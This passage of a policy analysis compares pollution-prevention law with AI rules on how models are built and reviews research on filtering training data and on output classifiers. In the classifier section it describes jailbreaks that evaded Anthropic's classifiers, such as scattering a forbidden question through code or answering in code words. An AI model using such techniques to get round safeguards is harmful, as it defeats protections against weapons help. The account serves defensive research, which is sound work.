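Bui also estimates that the federal Pollution Prevention Act reduced releases by 65 to 76 per cent, which is hard to believe. The Act only required firms to report more, and it applied to every state at once, so there were no unaffected plants for comparison. Anything else that reduced pollution after 1990 could have contributed to that estimate, including the tougher Clean Air Act that Congress passed the same year.

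#### When officials could not check the reports

Some of Bui's results reflect changes in reporting more than changes in pollution. Reported releases rose in states that charged filing fees, though a fee is unlikely to make a factory pollute more. Bui attributes the rise to firms expecting closer scrutiny and becoming less willing to under-report, since a regulator is more likely to punish a figure that is too low than one that is too high.

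Penalties for failing to report had no clear effect on releases of most chemicals. But they were associated with lower releases of chemicals that the Clean Air Act covered and of the 17 chemicals in EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme. Bui thinks this is because regulators could check those releases more easily, which made the threat of a penalty credible.

These findings are less certain than the overall one. They depend on which chemicals and states are analysed, and Bui left out states with numerical reduction targets when separating the effects of different programmes. In the early states, technical advice was associated with initially higher releases of all chemicals combined, but with lower releases when Clean Air Act chemicals were excluded.

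If officials cannot verify self-reported figures, a rise or fall may reflect a change in how honestly firms report. This also weakens Bennear's study, which used the same federal inventory. But it could make ineffective planning laws look effective only if firms in planning states understated their releases more than firms elsewhere, or moved below the reporting thresholds more often.

#### Whether the reductions lasted

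A firm may find the cheap improvements while writing its first plan and have less to find in later ones. Massachusetts seems to allow for this by letting experienced facilities plan reductions in water or energy use instead. The state's adjusted figures kept falling through 2024, which suggests that firms did not run out of improvements quickly, but those figures have the weaknesses already described.

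Bui found that training and outreach had a large effect at first, which then shrank. Technical advice became more effective over the years in some groups of plants and less effective in others. Bui plausibly suggests that the fading may have occurred because firms cut pollution voluntarily to head off stricter rules, then relaxed when few arrived. Bui leaves open whether the reductions were permanent.

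### Designing out accidents

Planning laws like the one in Massachusetts mostly concern normal operation, while inherently safer design is meant to prevent accidents. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, summed up the principle in the 1970s as "what you don't have, can't leak".

Engineers usually describe four ways to apply it. They can keep less of a hazardous substance on site, replace it with a safer one, use it under milder conditions, or simplify the process so that there are fewer ways for it to fail. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) distinguishes these from three kinds of added protection:

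- Passive measures, such as a blast wall or a bank of earth around a tank, work without anyone or anything having to act.
- Active measures, such as alarms and gas sensors, need power or moving parts.
- Procedural measures, such as a checklist for starting up a process, need people to follow them.

Since 2008, New Jersey has required plants that handle especially dangerous chemicals to review safer technology. Like the Massachusetts planning duty, the rule requires plants to study the options, and a plant can decide that an option is not feasible.

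#### The federal rule and its reversals

The federal government was slower to require companies to consider safer technology. EPA has regulated accident prevention at chemical plants, refineries and similar sites since 1996 under its Risk Management Program, which covered 11,510 facilities in 2023. In 1995, EPA asked for comments on requiring safer technology, but it did not require anyone to consider it until January 2017. The new rule required paper mills, refineries and chemical manufacturers with the most heavily regulated processes to analyse safer alternatives and record whether they were practicable.

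EPA removed that duty in 2019. Most of the 2017 rule never went into effect, according to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026). In 2024, under another president, EPA brought the duty back in a stronger form. Refineries and chemical manufacturers again had to analyse safer alternatives. A smaller group of 662 facilities also had to assess how practicable the inherently safer options were and then implement at least one protective measure. A plant was in this group if it met any of these conditions:

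- It stood within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant that the programme covered.
- It was a refinery that used hydrofluoric acid to make a component of petrol. This acid is lethal at 30 parts per million in air.
- It had had a reportable accident since its last hazard analysis.

Even this version did not require plants to adopt an inherently safer design. They had to consider removing the hazard, but they could comply by adding a passive measure such as a blast wall, or a combination of alarms and procedures that gave equal protection.

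Plants had until May 2027 to comply. In February 2026, EPA proposed to cancel these duties for existing plants and to require only an initial analysis for new processes. Some states and industry groups had already challenged the 2024 rule in court, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*.

EPA does not appear to have finalised its February proposal. The law firm Spencer Fane wrote in August, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), that a final rule was likely before the end of the year. In late September, the environmental group Earthjustice still described it as a proposal in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*. Until EPA finalises the proposal, the 2024 duties remain law, and firms have to decide whether to spend money preparing for a deadline that EPA may drop.

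#### What the accident data can show

EPA has drawn opposite conclusions from much the same evidence. In 2019 it found that accident rates in states and localities that already required something like safer-technology reviews were no lower than the national rate. It concluded that a national requirement would probably not reduce accidents.

New Jersey's environmental agency later sent EPA comments about the state's data, and in 2022 EPA changed its mind. The relevant industries in New Jersey had zero to two accidents a year, which EPA decided was too few to show whether the reviews worked.

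A rough calculation supports the 2022 view. Suppose a state would normally have one accident a year, and reviews would cut that by half. Over five years, officials would expect two or three accidents instead of five. But if accidents happen independently, a state where the reviews did nothing would still have about a one-in-eight chance of two or fewer. It would take many more years, or many more plants, to tell a very effective law from a useless one. A state may also adopt such a law because its plants are unusually dangerous, in which case an average accident rate could be a good result.

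However, the weakness of the 2019 comparison does not show that reviews work. In 2022 EPA relied on case studies, its own technical judgement, and the views of researchers and the Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates accidents. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that a plant with less of a toxic gas is safer, but they are weaker evidence that a legal duty to review designs would lead many plants to keep less of it.

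In 2026 EPA proposed to drop requirements where no specific data showed that they had reduced accidents or would do so. Such data could hardly exist for the federal design reviews, because plants had never had to carry them out. EPA also asked the public how it might collect better data, but dropping the review requirement at existing plants would remove the most obvious way to get it.

EPA's other main argument was that accidents were already falling, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The number of facilities fell by only about 7 per cent. This real improvement happened without a federal duty to review safer technology. As with the Massachusetts figures, though, the trend cannot show what would have happened under a different law, and accidents might have fallen further with the reviews in place.

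EPA also pointed out that most accidents with effects beyond the plant's boundary happened at facilities outside the group of 662. But the group had 27 per cent of those accidents (91 of 335 over ten years) and only about 6 per cent of regulated facilities, so its accident rate per facility was about six times the rate elsewhere. Part of the difference arises because having a recent accident was one way to enter the group. Still, the 2024 rule seems to have targeted roughly the right plants.

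#### Whether the reviews would be worth the cost

Cost is a stronger argument for the 2026 proposal. EPA estimates that the full set of duties would cost the 662 facilities about $209 million a year. Accidents at those facilities caused an average of $278 million a year in measured damage between 2014 and 2023. To pay for themselves, the duties would have to prevent about three-quarters of that damage, but EPA knew of no data suggesting they would prevent even half.

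That estimate leaves out some kinds of harm that EPA did not convert into money. A ten-year average is also a poor guide to the worst accidents. Preventing another Bhopal is a large part of the case for inherently safer design, but the average includes no benefit from avoiding one because no such disaster happened in that decade. Someone who thinks a catastrophic release is a realistic possibility could accept all of EPA's figures and still favour the rule.

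Hydrofluoric acid is the clearest example. Refineries have used other acids and catalysts successfully, so a safer design exists, but modifying or replacing an existing unit can cost $50 million to $900 million. EPA notes that six of the 43 refineries with hydrofluoric acid units accounted for 89 per cent of the group's accident costs, and argues that the agency should concentrate on plants with bad records. This works well for frequent accidents, but less well if the main worry is one very large release, which could come from a refinery that has never had a serious accident.

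EPA would take enforcement action against plants that have accidents, and might require design changes in individual cases. That avoids burdening well-run plants, but the changes would often come after the accident they could have prevented. EPA also argues that owners are in the best position to decide when a safer technology makes sense. This leaves out the other half of Coglianese and Lazer's premise, which is that firms have a weak motive to look for improvements that mainly benefit other people.

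EPA points out that a design change can also create new risks. A substitute chemical may have hazards that nobody has identified, and a plant's staff may have less experience with a new process. Forcing a hurried change could make a plant more dangerous. This is a stronger objection to requiring a particular technology than to requiring a study, since a good study would look for these problems.

The proposal keeps the initial analysis for new processes and extends it to every industry with processes in the programme's most demanding tier. EPA expects this to cost about $9 million a year. The figure is low partly because firms would have to study the options but would not have to adopt any. But a study is most likely to matter for a new process, because engineers can still change the design on paper, while the owner of an existing refinery may have to tear out equipment that works.

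### Voluntary promises

Governments and companies have also tried to prevent pollution without a legal duty. EPA invited more than 5,000 companies to join its 33/50 programme, which covered 17 chemicals. Bui reports that releases had fallen by more than the target by 1994, a year early. The voluntary approach may not explain the fall, because the Clean Air Act also regulated almost all of these releases, and firms that expected binding limits had good reason to start early. The 17 chemicals made up 21 per cent of an average plant's toxic releases by weight, but only 0.04 per cent once Bui removed substances that the Clean Air Act regulated.

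Responsible Care is a harder test because the chemical industry set the programme's terms itself. The main US trade association adopted it in the late 1980s, after Bhopal had damaged the industry's reputation, and required members to commit to its principles. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical firms and found that members improved their environmental performance no faster, and possibly more slowly. They blamed the lack of explicit penalties. Without them, a firm could join, share in the better reputation and leave the expensive changes to others.

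## Which AI rules already govern how a model is built?

Several AI laws already apply to how developers build models, but most are closer to the Massachusetts planning law than to a ban on a solvent. The European Union (EU), California and New York want developers of the largest models to study the risks, write down how they will manage them and publish some of the results. They mostly leave the training methods to the developer. China goes further, with a national standard under which companies should reject a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of its content is unlawful or harmful. In the United States, two members of Congress want to ban some kinds of model, but their bill is unlikely to pass soon.

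### Rules about outputs and uses

American states enacted almost 150 of more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the legal primer *Mapping AI Policy*. Their laws on false content mainly address pornography and elections. Nearly every state prohibits sexual deepfakes, and over half ban deceptive AI-made campaign material or require a disclaimer on it. Federal judges have blocked Hawaii's and California's laws on campaign material because they could also suppress parody and satire. Rules on AI output are therefore open to a legal challenge that emission limits don't face, because the output may be protected speech.

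The main federal output rule, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including an image made with AI. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act applies to the person who posts the image and the platform that hosts it. A company that only trained the image model has no duty under the Act, so the Act gives it no direct reason to train the model differently.

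The EU's AI Act deals with the same harm by regulating the AI system. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned "nudifiers". According to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), nobody may sell, supply or use a system that generates realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

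This is still an output rule, but the company supplying the system now has a reason to look at how it built the model. It could block requests with a filter, train the model to refuse, or leave nude images out of the training data. The quoted wording doesn't specify which method to use.

The Act's older bans took effect in February 2025 and mostly concern what AI is used for, such as scoring people on their social behaviour or inferring employees' emotions at work. The ban closest to a rule about data prohibits AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet or security cameras.

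Labelling duties apply to outputs too. The EU requires providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks on what their systems produce. That duty began in August 2026, though Jarovsky notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December. California and China have their own labelling laws. A label may help someone recognise a fake, but the model can still make the same fakes.

### China's limit on training data

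China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 gives the most detailed instructions about training data of any rule in force. It took effect in November 2025 and is based on *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document that the country's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024.

The company applies the 5 per cent limit twice. Before collecting data from a source, such as an online forum, it has to assess the content, and it must not collect from that source if more than 5 per cent is "unlawful or unhealthy". It then checks the collected data against the same limit before training on it. Suppose staff sample 1,000 posts from a forum. If 60 break the rules, the company cannot use any of the forum's posts, even the acceptable ones. If 40 break the rules, it may use the forum but still has to filter out the bad material with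 methods such as keyword lists, automatic classifiers and human spot checks.

A separate test covers the data as a whole. In the 2024 text, people examine a random sample of at least 4,000 items, and at least 96 per cent must pass. A sample of 4,000 can therefore contain at most 160 bad items.

The document also requires developers, during training, to treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main criteria for judging them. The finished service must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000 or more test questions. The Chinese approach therefore combines a prescriptive standard for the data with a performance standard for the output, and a company that follows the data standard exactly could still fail the output standard.

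Chinese content law determines what counts as unlawful or unhealthy, which includes inciting subversion of state power and harming the nation's honour as well as obscenity and violence. A collection of technical papers that could help someone make a biological weapon might contain none of this. The standard is therefore good evidence that a government can set numerical requirements for filtering training data, but much weaker evidence that such requirements make a model less dangerous.

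The standard is also formally only a recommendation, as the "T" in its number indicates. In practice, companies that offer influential AI services to the Chinese public must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities, and the standard describes what the assessment should cover. A laboratory that trains a model without offering it to the public in China does not face these requirements.

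### Data quality, disclosure and purpose

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets a performance standard for one input to a model, its training data. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the main deadline back by 16 months to 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Another group of high-risk systems has until August 2028.

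California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires disclosure but sets no standard for data quality. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians have had to post a summary of their training data. The summary covers where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer cleaned or processed it and why. A developer that filtered out nothing can comply by saying so, much as a factory can comply with the Pollution Prevention Act by reporting that it did nothing to reduce pollution at its source.

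xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged even this law in court at the end of 2025, arguing that it forces the company to give away trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. Chemical companies had a related worry in 1990 about what EPA would do with data on their processes.

A federal bill, the TRAIN Act, would let copyright owners use subpoenas to find out whether a developer had trained on their work. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as only introduced. The subpoenas would reveal more about particular works than a general summary would, but only to people who already suspected that a developer had used theirs.

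The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence depends on what the model is for, so a general image model isn't covered merely because a user could misuse it, but someone who fine-tunes it to produce abuse images would commit the offence. A person who only downloads the altered weights can also be guilty, because the offence covers possession.

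### Safety plans in California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and its main planning duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must explain, for instance, how the company decides that a model has become dangerous and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The company must also publish a report on each new model before releasing it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

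SB 53 is stricter than the Massachusetts chemical law in one respect, because a developer has to follow its own framework. If a developer promises in its framework to filter material about biological weapons out of the training data, skipping that step is a violation. But the developer decides whether to make that promise, so a cautious one has some reason to promise less. It can also change the framework later if it publishes the change and gives a reason.

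The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to qualify. This is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. The published framework may matter more than the fine, because employees, journalists and competitors can compare it with what the company does.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law, although New York allows only 72 hours to report an incident. *Mapping AI Policy* calls the two laws the beginnings of a de facto national standard. A developer can hardly train one version of a model for California and another for Texas,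 so this seems right, at least for companies that do business in both states.

### What the EU Act changes in a training run

The EU's duties for general-purpose models are the most detailed of the planning rules, so they best show what a developer would have to do differently. A company that plans to train a language model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and offer it in Europe would face the full set of duties, because the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations.

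Article 52 requires the company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The company usually plans its computing budget well ahead, so it may have to send this notice before training has finished. The notice does not require any change to the training.

**Article 53(1)(a)** requires the company to document how it trained the model, including its main design choices, where the data came from, how staff selected and filtered the data, and how much computing power they used. The company must give these records to the Commission's AI Office on request. Staff can still use whatever training methods they like, but they have to keep better notes during training because some of this information would be hard to reconstruct afterwards.

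**Article 53(1)(c), copyright.** This clause does affect the data. The company needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect notices from owners who refuse to let others mine their work. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with these duties. Companies that accept its copyright chapter agree to make their web crawlers follow a site's machine-readable instructions and avoid sites that courts or public authorities have identified as persistently infringing copyright.

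**Article 53(1)(d)** requires the company to publish a summary of its training content, using the Commission's template. For text collected from the web, the summary normally lists the largest 10 per cent of domains by volume. It also describes any steps the company took to remove illegal content. As in California, the company can comply without having done much filtering.

Article 55(1)(a) and (b) require the company to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act doesn't specify how. Under the Code's safety chapter, the company writes a framework before the model reaches the market, sets criteria for acceptable risk and continues only if the model meets them. It also runs lighter tests at chosen points during development, so a bad result could interrupt training.

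The Code's first example of a safety measure is "filtering and cleaning training data". Its other examples include filtering what users send and receive, training the model to refuse, and restricting access. A company can choose any suitable combination, so the Code doesn't require it to filter training data.

The Code does narrow the choice in one way, by requiring that safety measures withstand attacks such as malicious fine-tuning and that the company take account of how it will release the model. An output filter may be enough when the weights stay on the company's computers, but not for an open-weight model. A company that wants to release a dangerous model's weights may therefore have to change how it trains the model or keep the weights private.

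**Article 55(1)(c) and (d)** require the company to report serious incidents and to protect the model and its computers against theft and attack. The security duty may affect where training takes place and who has access to the weights, but not what the model learns.

A developer that already tested its models and kept good records could meet most of these requirements without changing what its models learn, though it would have to leave out material that copyright owners have withheld. The EU's most specific limit on training data therefore protects authors and publishers. The safety duty in Article 55 lets developers choose their data, but it could still affect training more if the AI Office refused to accept weak measures.

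The Code is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still follow the Act and show in some other way that it does.

### Delay and early enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, a date that the EU's simplification did not change, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

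The European Parliament approved the simplification in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and member state governments gave their final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy time. This seems fair for the rule on data quality, since the changes moved its deadline without altering the duty.

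The same revision added the nudifier ban, so the EU postponed a rule about what goes into a system while introducing one about its output. US pollution law moved in the other direction in the 1980s. One revision doesn't establish a trend, but legislators found it easier to agree on a harm that everyone could recognise than on the paperwork for preventing less visible ones.

China started earlier, in April 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China began a campaign against the misuse of AI and named poor management of training data as one of its targets. By June it reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products. That total also includes products with missing labels and apps that undress people in photographs, so it doesn't show how often officials punished a company for its training data.

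### Attempts to override state law

Congress has not passed an equivalent of SB 53, so American rules on how models are built depend on states keeping the power to make them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of a moratorium tried again that September with H.R. 5388, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act*, which proposed a temporary one. The bill went to a dozen House committees, and its last recorded action dates from December 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025).

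President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 remains binding unless a court or Congress overrides it. A president can also quickly undo an earlier executive order, as Trump did with President Biden's order on AI, which had required companies to report large computing clusters.

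Some later proposals would set national rules for developers. Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill would create a duty of care covering the design and development of AI, according to the summary in Office of Sen. Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. Eliminating "regulatory interstate chaos" is another aim listed in the bill's full title. A duty of care could cover training decisions that a planning law does not, because a court could find that a reasonable developer would have filtered its data. The court would probably make that finding only after someone had been harmed.

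In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which was not yet a formal bill. Its first part deals with the governance of the most advanced models.

### Proposed bans on dangerous models

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, goes much further than any of these. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also counts. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

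The phrase about easy modification limits how a developer could comply. A company could not make a banned model legal by adding a filter, or by training it to refuse in a way that someone else could easily undo. It would have to build a less capable model. The bill is therefore a design-stage rule, even though its main ban doesn't mention a training method.

The bill would also pause work on models trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). In Europe, developers whose models pass roughly the same threshold must send a notice and manage the risks. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed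 by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). EPA never had a comparable general power to approve a factory's process design.

#### The precursor traits

A separate ban covers systems with any of six "precursor" traits, which the bill defines as characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

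The most serious objection is that the ban would outlaw models already in use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, points out that the sponsors themselves said current models can automate AI research and get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list. It also notes that criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

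The argument is a convincing reading of the text. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, which is compatible with banning the most capable ones. Someone who thinks those models are already too dangerous might welcome a ban, but it would go much further than stopping a future superintelligence. Deception is an especially hard trait to write into a criminal law, since a model that bluffs in a card game also deceives people.

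#### A narrower ban on AI that builds AI

In November 2026 Casar called for a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Casar thought it might attract some Republican support. According to Reason, when asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the broader bill, which uses the term once without defining it. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna has planned a similar measure, the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

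A narrower bill would have to specify whether it banned an ability or an activity. The first precursor trait is an ability, so banning it would make a model that could automate research illegal even if its owner used it only to answer customers' questions. A ban on the activity would allow the model but forbid its owner to use it to develop a successor. That would be a prescriptive rule about the production process, the closest AI equivalent to telling a factory which machine it may not use.

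It would also affect current work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. A legislature would have to decide where help with programming ends and self-improvement begins, though researchers at these companies move gradually from one to the other.

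None of this is close to becoming law. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on less sweeping AI rules.

### How many rules prescribe a method?

The table leaves out the output rules and the American bills. It splits the EU Act into four rules because they work so differently.

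| Design-stage rule | What it governs | Form | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI standard | Training data, training and outputs | Prescriptive, with performance tests | In effect since November 2025 |
| EU copyright duty | Training data | Mostly prescriptive | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU data quality rule for high-risk systems | Training data | Performance | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
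| UK offence on abuse-image generators | Models made or adapted for this purpose | Prescriptive ban | In the Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 |
| EU training-data summary | Training data | Disclosure | Applies since August 2025 |
| California AB 2013 | Training data | Disclosure | In force since January 2026 |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Development and release | Management-based | Apply since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
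| California SB 53 | Development and release | Management-based | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Development and release | Management-based | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Five of the nine rules call for plans or disclosure. Three prescribe or prohibit something specific, but only the Chinese standard specifies what the developer of an ordinary model should do in training to make its answers safer. The count depends on how one divides the laws. Counting the EU Act as one rule gives six in total, three of which call only for plans or disclosure.

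The AI disclosures also lack the comparable measurements that made the chemical ones useful. Factories report pounds of listed chemicals, so Bennear could compare plants in different states. AI developers mostly describe their data and safety measures in prose. They may report a dataset's size, but no law gives them a common unit for how dangerous its contents were or how much of that danger they removed.

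## Can a dangerous ability or tendency be left out of a model from the start?

A law can only require developers to build safer models if they know how, and they partly know how to leave out some kinds of dangerous knowledge. Researchers have removed texts on a subject from the training data and produced models that know little about it but are otherwise about as good as models trained on all the data. However, these models were much smaller than the leading ones and could still use the missing information when someone supplied it. Nobody has found what to leave out of training to prevent tendencies such as deceiving people or cheating on tasks. Developers can instead add filters to the finished system, which costs little and works well as long as they control the system.

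### Filters on the finished system

The closest AI equivalent of a carbon adsorber is a classifier, a program that sorts text into harmful and harmless so the system can block the harmful text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the ones Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Staff write rules about what the model may discuss. For example, it may explain school chemistry but not how to purify a restricted chemical. A language model then writes examples of acceptable and unacceptable requests and answers, including translated and disguised ones, and the classifiers learn from these. One classifier checks what the user types, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

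Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a model protected by an early version of the classifiers, and offered up to $15,000 for success. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give, but this version also refused too many harmless requests. An improved version refused over 95 per cent of a separate set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

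Later attackers found two weaknesses. Some scattered a forbidden question through computer code and asked the model to reassemble it. Others got the model to answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with a classifier that reads each answer together with the question. To save money, all traffic first goes through a detector that needs very little compute and reads the model's internal calculations. It passes only about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the more expensive classifier.

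In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the new system, testers found one serious weakness and no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. Some of those requests were probably harmful, so the rate of wrongful refusals may be lower. The system needed only 3.5 per cent of the extra computing power that the previous generation had used. If the earlier classifiers added about 24 per cent to the computing power needed to run a model, the new ones add less than 1 per cent, although the two papers may not use the same baseline.

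Disguising a request also makes the model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to a hard science test, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32 per cent with the other.

These are good results for an end-of-pipe control. A developer that keeps its weights private would struggle to justify changing the training data on cost alone. But the model still has the dangerous knowledge, so safety depends on the classifiers continuing to work and the developer continuing to run them.

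### Leaving biology out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning about biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, with the same design but different data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

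Their filter had two stages. First, a program searched every training document for terms connected with biological threats. Another language model had collected these terms from about 24,000 scientific documents. More than 90 per cent of the training documents contained too few of the terms to need further checks. A small classifier could then read the rest and decide which were really about dangerous biology. This stage used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model.

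For the two main filtered models, the researchers filtered most of the data with the word list alone, which removed 8.4 per cent of the documents, many of them presumably harmless. The models differed only in a short final phase of training on higher-quality text. For one model, the researchers again removed everything the word list caught. For the other, they used the classifier to identify and keep harmless documents, which roughly halved the amount removed.

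The team tested the models with a standard set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also prepared a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple choice, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with the best method applied after training. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

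A model can fail a test because it lacks the knowledge or because it has been trained not to reveal what it knows. One way to tell the difference is to train the model further and see how quickly the ability appears. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens about biological threats. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps, or updates to the weights, more than ten times as many as models with earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text did not give the filtered models the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the safeguards the team had added to other models after training.

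#### A smaller effect at Anthropic

In a similar experiment at Anthropic, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), researchers filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data. Accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, and scores in other subjects did not fall significantly. Guessing alone would score 25 per cent, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance. The filter removed about a third of that margin, which the researchers report as a 33 per cent reduction. Because the unfiltered model scored so close to chance, this is weak evidence about what filtering would do to a model that scored much higher.

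The study is more useful for what it suggests about choosing a filter. The team tested several classifiers on sample documents written by a language model, and a large model following written instructions was the most accurate. But when they added it to their main filter as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the samples. Developers could therefore satisfy a rule requiring a certain accuracy with a filter that did nothing useful.

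#### Filtering words instead of documents

A document about farming may contain two sentences about a dangerous virus. A filter that works on whole documents must either remove the entire document or keep the sentences about the virus. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) hid individual tokens so that the model could still learn from the rest of the document. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving knowledge of biology.

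The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology but not in other sciences or the humanities.

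Rathi and Radford gave the same refusal training to an unfiltered model and to one filtered with their most thorough method, which had never seen the medical tokens. The filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. This is evidence against a worry developers might have, that a model must understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Document filtering did worse, because the model learned to refuse harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

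### Removing knowledge after it has been learned

Filtering requires a developer to train the model from scratch, which is very expensive for a large model. Unlearning is an attempt to get the same result with a finished model. A common method, RMU, trains the model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal signals, while it processes other text as before. In chemical terms, this is closer to treating waste inside the factory than to changing the solvent.

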